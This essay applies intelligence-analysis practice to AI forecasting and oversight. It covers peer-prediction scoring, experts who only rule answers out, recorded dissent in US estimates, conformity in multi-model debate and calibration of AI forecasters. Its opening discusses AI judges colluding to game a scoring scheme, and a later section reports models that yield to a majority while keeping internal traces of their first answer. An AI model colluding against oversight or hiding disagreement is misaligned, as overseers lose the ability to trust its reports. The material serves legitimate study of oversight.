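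Rewarding AI systems for their scores creates another problem. Alice could predict Bob honestly and then answer the question at random, so that he could never predict her answer. Qiu and colleagues describe a version meant to prevent this, in which Alice only answers the question. A third party, Carol, reads her answer and states how likely Bob's answer is, and Alice scores higher when her answer helps Carol predict his. If Alice and Bob have both seen evidence of a shipment of pumps, Alice does well by reporting it.

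But if only Alice knows about the shipment, reporting it won't help Carol predict Bob's answers, so Alice has no reason to mention it. This is a serious weakness in intelligence, where the most valuable facts often come from a single source. Alice, Bob and Carol could also collude. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a large and varied group of judges, including people, so that nobody can be sure they are the only one who knows a fact, but they call this a heuristic and not a robust solution. Shared errors would remain a problem, because models that make the same mistake predict each other's answers well.

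### Experts who only rule things out

Human experts may be able to check part of an answer even when none can check the whole. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) give the example of a cardiologist who cannot diagnose a patient but can rule out heart disease. They show how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from the answers that experts rule out.

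Suppose officials have many sites, each of which is an enrichment plant, a pump factory, a bottling factory or a warehouse. For each site they pick one of four specialists at random and ask only whether it belongs to her category. If she says no, they check whether the AI had chosen the option she ruled out. A correct AI never chooses it. A wrong AI has chosen one of three wrong options, so the specialist will have ruled out that particular one a third of the time. If K is the number of options and q is the share of rejections in which the AI avoided the rejected option, then

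accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options and a q of 90%, the AI's accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. Rejections carry less information than full answers, so at 70% accuracy, officials need about 3.9 times as many rejections as full answers to get an equally precise estimate.

The formula assumes that the list includes the right answer, that only one option is right, that officials choose the specialist at random, and that her rejections are reliable. It triples any error in q, so if mistaken rejections lower q from 90% to 88%, the estimated accuracy falls from 70% to 64%. Yin and colleagues tested the method on questions from medicine and finance, where nobody had tried to disguise the answer. But the builders of a covert plant may have disguised it as a pump factory, and the pump specialist could then be unable to rule that explanation out.

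The estimate also describes the AI's accuracy over many sites, so it cannot show what is in any one building. For State X, officials could ask all four specialists about the site. If the pump, bottling and warehouse specialists each rejected their own category for reasons that others could check, the case for a plant would become much stronger, unless the building is something not on the list.

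## Reaching a joint estimate and recording dissent

A minister still wants one document when specialists disagree about State X. In a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), an agency that cannot accept a joint judgment may record a dissent.

### How agencies write an estimate

A senior official or member of Congress usually requests the estimate. The national intelligence officer for the subject then writes terms of reference, which set out the questions, drafting responsibilities and timetable, according to the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates*. The agencies comment on this plan before analysts write a first draft. Experts from the agencies then prepare objections to the draft, and representatives meet to review it line by line. The heads of the agencies then approve the text, change it or send it back.

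*The Law and Custom of the National Intelligence Estimate* (Kent, 1976) describes the meetings Kent's office ran. The best representatives brought sheets with the sentence they objected to crossed out and a replacement underlined, while the worst objected that a paragraph made them uncomfortable but could not say why. An ordinary estimate took six to eight weeks, and a major one on Soviet forces could take six to eight months.

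In Kent's time, the estimate formally belonged to the director of central intelligence, so the other agencies could not outvote him. He could not make them agree either, and an agency that still objected stated its view in a footnote. Later dissents often appeared in the main text. The law now requires the National Intelligence Council to include other agencies' views in estimates "whenever the Council considers appropriate" (Congressional Research Service, 2008), which leaves it some discretion.

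### What agreement gains and costs

Kent thought coordination improved many more estimates than it damaged. Representatives corrected errors and added facts, and he often saw a far-fetched argument collapse once other agencies examined the evidence. But he ran the process himself, and he gives no count of the estimates it improved or damaged.

Agencies can also agree by choosing vague words. If one agency thinks there is a 90% chance that State X is building a plant and another thinks the chance is 30%, both can sign a statement that State X "may" be building one, which gives the minister less information than either number. Kent saw dissent as the way to avoid such "meaningless platitudes", because an agency that could object separately had less reason to make the main text vague. This did not always work, and Ford (1993) reports in *Estimative Intelligence* that readers often complained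 of receiving "porridge".

Ford, a former acting chairman of the council, also notes that the first draft dominates the discussion, whatever its quality. Representatives may spend hours on its sentences without asking which explanation it left out. Keith Clark, a colleague of Kent's, preferred estimates in which analysts gave a judgment and their reasons, then admitted that they might be wrong and explored the less likely outcome. Analysts can do this even when nobody dissents.

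Some dissents served the interests of the service that made them. According to Kent, in years when the Air Force wanted money for a nuclear-powered aircraft, it would object to any suggestion that Moscow had little interest in one. The Navy disputed any hint that boats were slipping supplies past its blockade of South Vietnam. Kent accepted that many officers sincerely equated their service's strength with the nation's security. He could not remember a dispute in which one side had lacked access to the relevant evidence, so a reader could not settle these disputes by asking which side had seen more.

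### Cuba, 1962

In the summer of 1962, Soviet ships carried large quantities of arms to Cuba. In CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), which the agency heads approved on 19 September, analysts judged that Moscow valued its position there mainly for political reasons. They thought Moscow was unlikely to send medium-range nuclear missiles, because doing so would risk American intervention and break with past Soviet policy. The first missiles had already arrived, and an American spy plane photographed them on 14 October.

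John McCone, the CIA's director, had suspected missiles since August. He reasoned that the Soviet Union would not install so many anti-aircraft missiles unless it had something important to protect. But he was on his honeymoon in France when his deputy chaired the meeting that approved the estimate. The next day, a cable usually attributed to McCone urged analysts to reconsider, arguing that Moscow might take an unexpected risk because a base in Cuba would give it so much bargaining power elsewhere. The State Department published the cable as *Telegram 25591 to McCone, September 20*.

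No agency had dissented on the missiles in Cuba, and the director could not dissent because the estimate was officially his own. A reader would have seen agreement on the main question, even though the director doubted the answer. According to the Congressional Research Service, Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director, wrote in 1987 that a later director, William Casey, had also approved an estimate he disagreed with, and had done so more than once.

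In *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, Kent (1964) defended the analysts by arguing that Soviet leaders had made a serious mistake that no one could reliably have predicted. In *The Perils of Analysis*, Michael Douglas Smith (2007) replies that Kent had described many of the mental traps that catch analysts, and that knowing about them had not been enough. McCone's argument suggested something specific to look for, and a formal dissent could have put it in front of everyone who read the estimate. His success does not show that officials should always prefer the director's hunches.

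### Iraq, 2002

The October 2002 estimate on Iraq did contain dissents. The Iraq Survey Group later investigated all three disputed subjects.

| Dissenting agency | What it disputed | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| State Department's intelligence bureau | That the evidence showed Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, and that its aluminium tubes were for centrifuges | No rebuilt programme; rockets were the best explanation for the tubes |
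| Energy Department | That the tubes were for centrifuges, though it agreed that Iraq was rebuilding the programme | The department was right about the tubes and wrong about the programme |
| Air Force | That Iraq was developing drones mainly to spread chemical or biological agents | No evidence of this purpose; reconnaissance was more likely |

In the declassified *Key Judgments* (2002), the Air Force pointed out that the new drone's small size suggested it was for reconnaissance. Each dissenting agency was right about the point it disputed. But some of the estimate's worst errors drew no dissent. No agency disputed the claims that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and the biological weapons claim relied heavily on Curveball.

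President George W. Bush received a one-page summary that included the State and Energy departments' view of the tubes, according to National Journal (2006). In 2003 a White House official said neither Bush nor his national security adviser had read the footnotes in the full estimate. Congressional aides later said only about six senators had read beyond the estimate's five-page summary.

The public saw even less. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) compared the classified estimate with the unclassified version the CIA published, and found that the public version stated judgments as facts. For example, it dropped "We judge" from "We judge Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW [biological weapons] agents". It also said that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but did not name their agencies. Readers could not tell that the doubters included the Energy Department,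 which had the government's leading centrifuge experts.

Analysts wrote the classified estimate in about three weeks, less than half the time an estimate usually took in Kent's day. The Silberman–Robb commission, which also investigated Curveball, found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgments, but it concluded that analysts had worked in an atmosphere that discouraged doubt. Political pressure can discourage doubt without anyone giving an order, and such pressure is harder to prove than an order.

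### Iran, 2007

The agencies changed their methods after Iraq. Their November 2007 estimate on Iran included a box that defined its probability words and levels of confidence. According to the box, "high confidence" generally meant that analysts had high-quality information or a question that allowed a solid judgment, but such judgments could still be wrong.

In a 2007 estimate, US intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had stopped its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003, and with moderate confidence that it had not restarted it by mid-2007. The Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the entire programme, because of gaps in the evidence. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought Iran probably could not make enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb before 2013, while the other agencies thought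 it might do so as early as 2010. The agencies recorded these disagreements beside the relevant judgments, and the government included them when it published the key judgments.

Even so, many readers remembered only the halt. A footnote defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and secret uranium work, not the enrichment that Iran carried out openly. Bush later complained that the estimate had limited his military options. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003, and that some activities had continued afterwards. These findings broadly support the main judgment and, to some extent, the doubts about how complete the halt was.

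### Venezuela, 2025

In March 2025, President Donald Trump invoked a wartime law from 1798 to deport alleged members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. He claimed that Nicolás Maduro's government was directing the gang. In April, the National Intelligence Council wrote in a short assessment, less formal than an NIE, that Maduro's government probably was not directing the gang's activities in the United States.

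The FBI agreed with this but dissented in part. It thought some Venezuelan officials were helping gang members migrate and using them to destabilise other countries, including the United States. The dissent was useful because the public debate often confused whether some officials had helped the gang with whether the government was directing it, and the dissent separated the two questions.

The government released the memo in May after a freedom of information request. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, soon dismissed Michael Collins, the council's acting head, and his deputy. Her office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence. But in emails that became public that month, her acting chief of staff had asked Collins to have the analysis rewritten so that critics could not use it against her or the president.

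After such dismissals, a reader of the council's next unanimous assessment cannot tell whether the analysts agreed or were afraid to object. Similarly, if a developer retrains an AI model until it stops disagreeing, a reader cannot tell whether the model agrees or has only been trained not to object.

US forces captured Maduro in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him and the gang's leader in the same indictment. The charges mainly concern drug trafficking, and a conviction would not by itself show that Maduro directed the gang's activities in the United States.

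### Whether dissenters are usually right

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often dissenters were right. People remember the Iraq dissents because they were right, but the Air Force was wrong in the late 1950s when it predicted a much larger Soviet force of heavy jet bombers than the joint estimate did. In 1960 the Air Force dissented from an estimate of Soviet long-range missiles because it expected more, and the Army and Navy, which were closer to the truth, dissented because they expected fewer.

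Some disputes cannot be scored. In 1956 Allen Dulles, then the CIA's director, disagreed with the other agencies about how Arab states would react if the United States sent arms to Israel. Kent reports that Washington did not send them, so nobody learned who was right. One of Kent's rules also made it harder for readers to judge a dissenter's record. It barred an agency from using a footnote to point out that others had since accepted its earlier dissent.

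Dissents can be useful even if most of them are wrong. Suppose the majority is wrong in 10 of 100 estimates, and at least one agency dissents from 4 of those 10 and from 9 of the other 90. Only 4 of the 13 dissents are then right, but a dissent still raises the chance that the majority is wrong from 10% to 31%, and the absence of one lowers it to 7%. To find the real figures, researchers would have to score every estimate on a subject, including those without dissents.

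### When AI models discuss a question

A government could ask several AI models about State X and let them discuss their answers until they agreed, but the models might conform without being persuaded. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. His subjects repeated the wrong answer about a third of the time, but far less often when one of the actors gave the right answer.

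*Minority Sentinel* (2026) reports that when Choi and colleagues compared discussion with a vote among models that had answered separately, accuracy did not differ significantly once both groups combined their answers in the same way. An example shows how this can happen. If five models each have an independent 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, a majority vote will be right 68% of the time. If they discuss the question first and all adopt the majority's answer, they will still be right 68% of the time, but a reader will see five identical answers even when the original split was three to two. If each model instead keeps copying another model chosen at random until all five agree, their shared answer will be right only 60% of the time, no better than one model's.

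*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) tested how well language models solve logic puzzles by discussing them. Models that began in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time. When the majority was wrong, results depended much more on the model, and weaker models had trouble recognising good arguments. Discussion can therefore correct a wrong majority, but mainly when the models can tell which argument is better. Officials cannot assume that models have this ability on a question the officials are unable to judge themselves.

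In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), one round of debate removed nearly all disagreement, and by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous. Before the debate, the researchers could correct some errors by replacing one vote with the result of a separate check. After the debate, this no longer worked, because one vote can reverse a three-to-two decision but not a unanimous one.

*Group Perspective Matters* (2026) measured how often a model in the minority switched to the majority's answer. It compared ordinary debate with DEAR, a method that trains models to choose which other models to take into account and how to respond to them. All the results come from one small model, Qwen3-8B.

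| Questions | Method | Correct minority switched to a wrong majority | Wrong minority switched to a correct majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | Ordinary debate | 43.3% | 65.2% |
| School maths | DEAR | 12.5% | 84.2% |
| Harder maths | Ordinary debate | 51.4% | 73.9% |
| Harder maths | DEAR | 18.3% | 82.5% |
| Common misconceptions | Ordinary debate | 41.7% | 79.3% |
| Common misconceptions | DEAR | 18.3% | 86.7% |

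Ordinary debate corrected many wrong minority answers but suppressed about half of the correct ones on harder maths. DEAR reduced this loss but did not eliminate it. On school maths, overall accuracy barely changed, from 93.5% to 94.0%, probably because a correct minority rarely faced a wrong majority. A panel's overall accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to whether it keeps a correct answer that only one model gave.

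A model that gives in to its colleagues may not have changed its reasoning. *Silent Dissent* (2026) tested models on questions with a hidden intermediate step, such as identifying a country before naming its capital. Each model first answered alone, then saw scripted colleagues all give a wrong answer that belonged to a different country. After giving in, three of the four models still showed stronger internal traces of the original country than of an unrelated one, although the difference was large in only one model. This does not prove that the models still believed their first answers, but it is a reason not to assume that every model that switches has been persuaded.

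Officials should collect each model's answer and reasons before any discussion, and keep them. If a model later changes its answer, they should record why. A new fact about State X may justify the change, but disagreement from four other models is a much weaker reason, especially when those models share errors.

### What a recorded dissent should contain

Suppose three models on a panel of five give a 90% probability to a plant in State X, and two give 15%. The average is 60%. It would also be 60% if all five had given 60%, but the minister would be in a different position because the panel would agree.

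In the divided panel, the whole dispute might be about whether the intercepted order for centrifuge parts is genuine. Both sides could accept that a genuine order would justify 90% and a forged one 15%. A useful dissent would state this:

> We put the probability of a plant at 15%, not 90%, because we think a rival service forged the order. If the order is genuine, we accept 90%. The supplier's shipping records should show whether it received the order.

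Even without knowing how to detect a forgery, the minister can see that officials should look for the shipping records before anyone sabotages the site. The minister could not learn this from the average. But the average may still be the best single number if the minister has to act today, and researchers can score it later, so the estimate should include both the average and the dissent.

The minister also needs some reason to take the dissent seriously or to discount it. The written dissent should include what the dissenters know about forgeries, whether they would benefit from being believed, and how often they have been right in similar disputes. If the dissenters are AI models, it should list their versions and whether they reached 15% before or after seeing the other answers. The dissent should appear next to the 90% in every summary, because a minister who reads only one page may never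 see a footnote in the full estimate.

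## Scoring past forecasts against what happened

A minister would want to know how often dissenters had been right before giving weight to their dissent, and would want the same record for the State X system. To build such a record, somebody has to find old forecasts, establish what happened, and score them. Many forecasts are too vague to score, so agencies first have to change how analysts write.

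### Words that readers understand differently

In March 1951, a US estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later, as Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence with him, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

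Kent and one of these colleagues drew up a table of what the words should mean.

| Phrase | Probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

They reserved "possible" for important events that nobody could give odds for, and banned phrases such as "distinctly possible". Colleagues whom Kent called poets thought this gave language a false precision. Others ignored the table, and he gave up trying to have it printed in every estimate. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey from the same period, which found general agreement on "probable" and some equivalents but a lot of disagreement about other terms. The numerical definitions in ICD 203 are close to what Kent wanted.

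Early in 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, also used a vague phrase when they evaluated a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro. They wrote that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success". According to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), the chiefs had privately put the chance at about 30%, while President John F. Kennedy took the phrase to mean that the odds were good. The landing at the Bay of Pigs that April failed. General David Gray, who wrote the report, later regretted leaving out the number.

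The story may be oversimplified. It comes from a book published in 1979, and after a plan fails, people may remember meaning lower odds by a vague phrase than they did at the time. The memorandum also gave clearer warnings: the chiefs wrote that success would depend on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial reinforcements, and that their view of the exiles' fighting ability rested on second- and third-hand reports. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, Kennedy and his advisers discussed the evaluation on 8 February, and he concentrated on what the exiles could do if the landing failed. A figure of 30% would have been harder to misread, but it might not have stopped him from going ahead.

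Friedman and colleagues studied 888,328 forecasts in which 1,832 people gave numerical probabilities for political events. When the researchers rounded these probabilities to match the categories that agencies use, such as the seven steps from "remote" to "almost certain", the forecasts became less accurate. The forecasters' distinctions between, say, 60% and 70% therefore contained real information, although many analysts believe that nobody can be that precise about world politics.

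### What a scorable claim needs

Even a forecast that gives a numerical probability can't be scored if nobody can tell whether the event happened. In 2006 Stratfor, a private intelligence company, forecast that the crisis over Iran's nuclear programme "likely will result in Tehran eventually backing down". If Iran signed a compromise, each side could claim that the other had backed down, and if it signed nothing, Stratfor could say that Iran would still back down later. The forecast needed a deadline and a description of what would count as backing down.

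The State X claim is about the present, but officials still have to decide what will settle it and by when. They could ask for the probability that inspectors will have found centrifuges, or clear traces of them, at the site by a certain date. This differs from the probability that the plant exists. If there is a 90% chance of a plant, and inspectors would find proof of a real one 80% of the time, the chance that they find proof is only 72%. Scoring the 90% against the inspectors' findings would make an accurate system look overconfident. Officials should ask for both probabilities now, and decide how to score the claim if State X refuses to admit the inspectors.

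### Scoring forecasts that were written vaguely

Most existing reports don't meet this standard, but researchers can still score them. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, took 14 published documents, including the key judgments of two National Intelligence Estimates, and extracted 237 forecasts. They then followed three steps:

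1. Several readers wrote down the probability that they thought the document gave each event, whatever they believed themselves. The researchers averaged these figures.
2. Other people, who had not seen the documents, investigated whether each event had happened. They could answer that it had, that it had not, or that they were unsure.
3. The researchers compared the inferred probabilities with these answers.

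According to one estimate, outside actors were "not likely to be a major driver of violence" in Iraq. One reader took this to mean an 80% chance that outsiders would not be a major driver, and another took it to mean 85%. Of the two people who checked the outcome, one thought outsiders had been a major driver and the other could not tell, so the researchers counted the forecast as wrong.

Lehner and colleagues could settle 187 of the 237 forecasts. On average, the inferred probabilities were about 11 percentage points away from how often the events happened, which is fairly good calibration. Discrimination was much worse, with an average probability of 74% for events that happened and 52% for events that did not. They attribute this partly to analysts leaving out obvious cases and events they consider unlikely, so that most of the forecasts fell between 70% and 90%.

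The people checking outcomes agreed only 79% of the time when both gave a definite answer. If each is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.79, which gives p = 0.88.

Correcting for this error rate changed the results very little. At the 90% level, for example, it raised the share of events that happened from 80% to 84%. But if both people had read the same misleading news reports, their mistakes would not be independent, and the correction would be too small.

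This method has other people read the text, which keeps the analyst's memory of what it meant out of the score. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010), in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, suspect that analysts remember "may occur" as having meant "probable" when the event happens and "improbable" when it doesn't. They cite research in which political experts' memories of their own forecasts shifted 10 to 15 points towards what had happened.

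### The first attempt and the case against it

Kent's office had no such method when it began reviewing its estimates. Between 1955 and 1962 the US agencies completed nearly 150 of these reviews, called validity studies. Most found that an estimate's main conclusions had held up, and the reviewers spent most of their effort explaining the mistakes. A 1958 study covered more than 80 estimates on the Soviet Union and identified three serious failures. Analysts had not foreseen Soviet involvement in the Middle East in 1955, the upheavals in eastern Europe in 1956, or how Soviet policy would change after Stalin's death. The reviewer traced these failures to a reluctance to believe that the Soviet bloc would change, which a count of right and wrong answers would not have revealed.

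The reviewers handled uncertain forecasts less well. A 1956 estimate gave Algeria a somewhat better than even chance of a settlement within a year. None came, and the reviewers called the estimate incorrect, even though events with a 55% chance should fail to happen almost half the time. The quality of the studies dismayed Kent, and he was relieved when the agencies let them lapse.

Smith (1969) explained in *On The Accuracy Of National Intelligence Estimates* why he had given up on a complete tally. Nearly two decades of estimates contained at least 25,000 judgments, and most of them were too easy to be worth counting. He compared a score based on them to the batting average of a major league team playing against amateurs. Many of the others could not be checked. Analysts might forecast how countries would respond to an action the United States never took. And if they forecast 500 missiles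 and the Soviet Union built 510, somebody would have to decide how large an error to allow.

Smith also thought that readers judged the estimates by two or three cases that mattered to them. There were enough errors and successes for either a critic or a supporter to compile a long list. Smith's examples of success included a March 1957 estimate that the Soviet Union could launch a satellite by the end of the year, which it did in October with Sputnik.

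The number of judgments is the weakest of these objections. A random sample of 400 out of 25,000 would give the share of correct judgments to within about five percentage points. Random sampling would also stop the agencies' critics and supporters from choosing their own examples. *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) argues that the absence of a record hurts the agencies, because Congress holds hearings when a forecast fails and has no overall accuracy figures to compare the failure with.

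Smith's point about easy questions is stronger. A good score has to compare analysts with what someone could achieve without their skill.

### How the Brier score separates skill from easy questions

The Brier score is the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The 90% forecast of a plant in State X scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the plant exists and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. A 55% forecast of an Algerian settlement would have scored about 0.30, only a little worse than a 50% forecast.

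Researchers split the score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

The uncertainty term is the score a forecaster would get by giving every event the same probability, equal to how often the events happen overall. The discrimination term is larger when events given different probabilities happened at very different rates. The miscalibration term measures the squared gap between each stated probability and how often events given that probability happened.

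For example, an analyst estimates the probability that each of 20 sites has a plant. She gives 80% to ten sites, and nine of them have one. She gives 20% to the other ten, and one of them does. Half of the sites have plants, so uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The rates in the two groups, 90% and 10%, are each 0.4 away from the overall rate, so discrimination is 0.4² = 0.16. Each stated probability is 0.1 away from the rate in its group, so miscalibration is 0.1² = 0.01. Her score is 0.25 − 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.10. She sorts the sites well but is underconfident. If she had said 90% and 10%, her score would have been 0.09.

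In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 Canadian analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. The analysts had attached numbers to their forecasts in internal drafts between 2005 and 2011, but the finished reports left them out. Two experts from outside the analysts' division established what had happened.

| Part of the score | Value |
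|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.240 |
| Discrimination (subtracted) | 0.182 |
| Miscalibration (added) | 0.016 |
| Brier score | 0.074 |

Someone who knew only the overall rate would have scored 0.240, so the analysts did far better. They put 94% of the events on the correct side of 50%. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, and everyone did better on easier questions.

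Like the analyst in the example, they were underconfident. Events they rated as likely happened more often than they forecast, and events they rated as unlikely happened less often. The gap was larger on harder questions and on questions that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts are cautious because they have to defend their forecasts to managers and other sceptical readers. The analysts still made few forecasts near 50%, so they were not simply avoiding commitment.

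### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

A consistent bias can be corrected without asking the analysts anything more. Mandel and Barnes raised the odds in each forecast to a power and found that a power of 2.2 worked best. A forecast of 75% has odds of 3 to 1, which become about 11 to 1, or 92%. They then rounded each result to the nearest of the nine probabilities that the Canadian unit used, so 60% became 75%, 75% became 90%, and 90% became 100%. The typical gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened fell from 12.7 points to 4.6, which would lower the Brier score to roughly 0.06.

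The researchers chose the power using the same forecasts on which they measured the improvement, so it would probably help less with new ones. They also warn other agencies not to copy it before studying their own forecasts. If the State X government applied it to its AI system, 90% would become 99%, which would make matters worse if the system was already overconfident. Even for the Canadian unit, turning 90% into 100% means telling a minister that an event is certain when it will sometimes fail to happen, a drawback that the average score doesn't show.

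### Forecasts left out of the score

The 1,514 forecasts came from a set of 3,881 judgments. The researchers did not score the quarter that were explanations, such as why a leader had acted as he did, or the 15% that were conditional forecasts. Of the remaining 2,315 forecasts, 372 had no number because the analysts had used words such as "could" or "might". Another 381 had outcomes too ambiguous to classify, and the researchers dropped 48 for other reasons. The score therefore covers 39% of the analysts' judgments.

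Mandel and Barnes added omitted forecasts back to see whether leaving them out had made the analysts look more accurate. When they gave ambiguous outcomes partial values, such as 0.5 where nobody could tell what had happened, the Brier score rose to 0.090. When they treated forecasts without a number as 50%, it was 0.097. Both are still good scores. But scoring against an outcome of 0.5 is lenient, because a 90% forecast then scores 0.16, when it would score 0.81 if the event had not in fact happened. The check also leaves out the explanations and the conditional forecasts.

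### Why other studies find overconfidence

Other evidence about national security officials is much less favorable. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected more than 60,000 probability judgments from nearly 2,000 military officers and civilian officials from over forty countries. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and most of them would have scored better by answering 50% to every question.

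The statements that participants rated as more likely were true more often, so they did know something. But their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit, and 96% of them would have scored better by being less certain every time. Before starting, a randomly chosen group spent two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier participants. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better). The training helped, but they still scored worse than someone who always answers 50%.

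The officials were also too inclined to believe whatever statement they were shown. For example, half of them might estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, while the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two averages should have added up to 100%, but across 280 such pairs they came to 110%. An official who asks only whether State X has an enrichment plant may get an estimate that is too high for the same reason.

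The Canadian and survey results can both be right, because they came from very different kinds of work. The Canadian analysts were specialists writing about their own regions. They chose which forecasts to make, consulted other experts, and had managers who reviewed their work. Friedman's participants answered 30 to 40 set questions on a wide range of subjects, with little time for each. He describes their answers as intuitions, which are only one part of a finished assessment.

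A third study makes it doubtful that review cures overconfidence. Nicholas Miller examined 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation from US National Intelligence Estimates, which several agencies review line by line. According to Friedman's summary, the early judgments were quite overconfident and later ones improved. In another study Friedman cites, Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner scored 99 forecasts by US analysts and found overconfidence on some subjects, underconfidence on others and poor calibration overall. An agency would have to score the same analysts' probabilities before and after review to isolate its effect.

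For State X, Miller's result matters more than the Canadian one because it concerns the same subject. A government should also score an AI system on the kind of work it will rely on. If the 90% came from a system that spent hours on documents and revised its own draft, a test of the same model's instant answers could greatly overstate or understate the system's reliability.

### When a forecast changes what happens

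Some forecasts can't be scored fairly however carefully analysts word them. A US estimate in the 1950s suggested that Brazil would move further to the left. The United States then gave Brazil substantial economic aid, which the reviewers thought helped keep it on a moderate course. The forecast was wrong, but perhaps only because officials had read it. A 1961 review of estimates on India made the same point about forecasts overtaken by changes in American policy.

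Analysts can forecast what will happen if their government does nothing new. But if the government does act, nobody can score the forecast. As a result, the warnings that officials take most seriously are the most likely to be missing from the record of scored forecasts, which then consists mostly of forecasts that nobody acted on.

### How many cases a record needs

Even when outcomes are clear, a short record proves little about a system's calibration. Suppose a system's 90% forecasts come true only 80% of the time. On average, 16 out of 20 such forecasts would come true. But even if the system were perfectly calibrated, there would be a 13% chance that 16 or fewer came true.

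Officials need about 85 settled forecasts to detect the difference reliably. With that many, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting the overconfident system and a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a calibrated one. The forecasts must also be reasonably independent, because a single mistake about one smuggling network could make all 85 forecasts about it fail.

Testing forecasts of rare events takes more cases than officials could collect. They would need nearly 1,000 to tell a true annual risk of 2% from a claimed 1% with the same reliability. So few covert enrichment plants have ever been discovered that no system can have a long record on them alone. The Brier score also barely separates good forecasts of rare events from bad ones. If an event happens once in a hundred cases, a forecaster who correctly says 1% every time scores 0.0099, and one who says it can never happen scores 0.0100.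 Relying on the second forecaster would be dangerous for a government planning for nuclear war.

### How well calibrated AI forecasters are

AI systems can build a record much faster because they can answer thousands of questions in a day. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test in which models and people forecast future events. In October 2025 the institute reported difficulty-adjusted Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. From the trend, the institute projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

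Some systems built around a model may have caught up sooner. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur and colleagues, 2025) describes one that searches the news, makes several forecasts and reconciles them. The paper reports that the system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but did worse than market prices on a harder set of questions.

A forecaster can have good average accuracy and still be poorly calibrated. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five leading models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, all settled after the models' training ended. All five were overconfident. The best calibrated, Claude Opus 4.5, had an average gap of 12 points between its stated confidence and how often it was right. GPT-5.2, using its longest reasoning, had a gap of about 40 points, though it picked the right answer about as often as the others.

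The system described by Alur and colleagues had the opposite problem. Its raw forecasts stayed too close to 50%, so the researchers moved them closer to 0% or 100%, much as Mandel and Barnes did with the Canadian forecasts. There is therefore no standard correction for AI, because the direction of the error can depend on the model and on whether the system averages several answers. Spiro's three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", as Friedman's officials did.

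Developers have since released much stronger models, which probably forecast more accurately. But greater accuracy doesn't guarantee that events they rate 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. A government would have to measure this for the exact set-up that produced the State X report.

### How leaked answers distort a test

Testing an AI on old questions is quick, but the model may already have access to the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2025) describes several ways this can happen. A model's training data may include material from after its official cut-off date. A search engine restricted to older pages may return an old article with later updates.

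A few leaked answers can make a mediocre forecaster look good. If a model would score 0.20 without leaks (lower is better), leaking the answers to 30% of the questions reduces its overall score to about 0.14. Leaks also hide overconfidence, because a model can be both certain and right on questions whose answers have leaked.

The choice of questions can also give the answer away. Suppose officials test a system in 2026 on questions written in 2024, such as "Will inspectors confirm a secret plant in this country by 2030?" They can score only questions that are already settled, and a question like this one is usually settled four years early because inspectors have found a plant. Almost every question in the test will therefore have the answer "yes", and a system that always predicts a plant will score very well.

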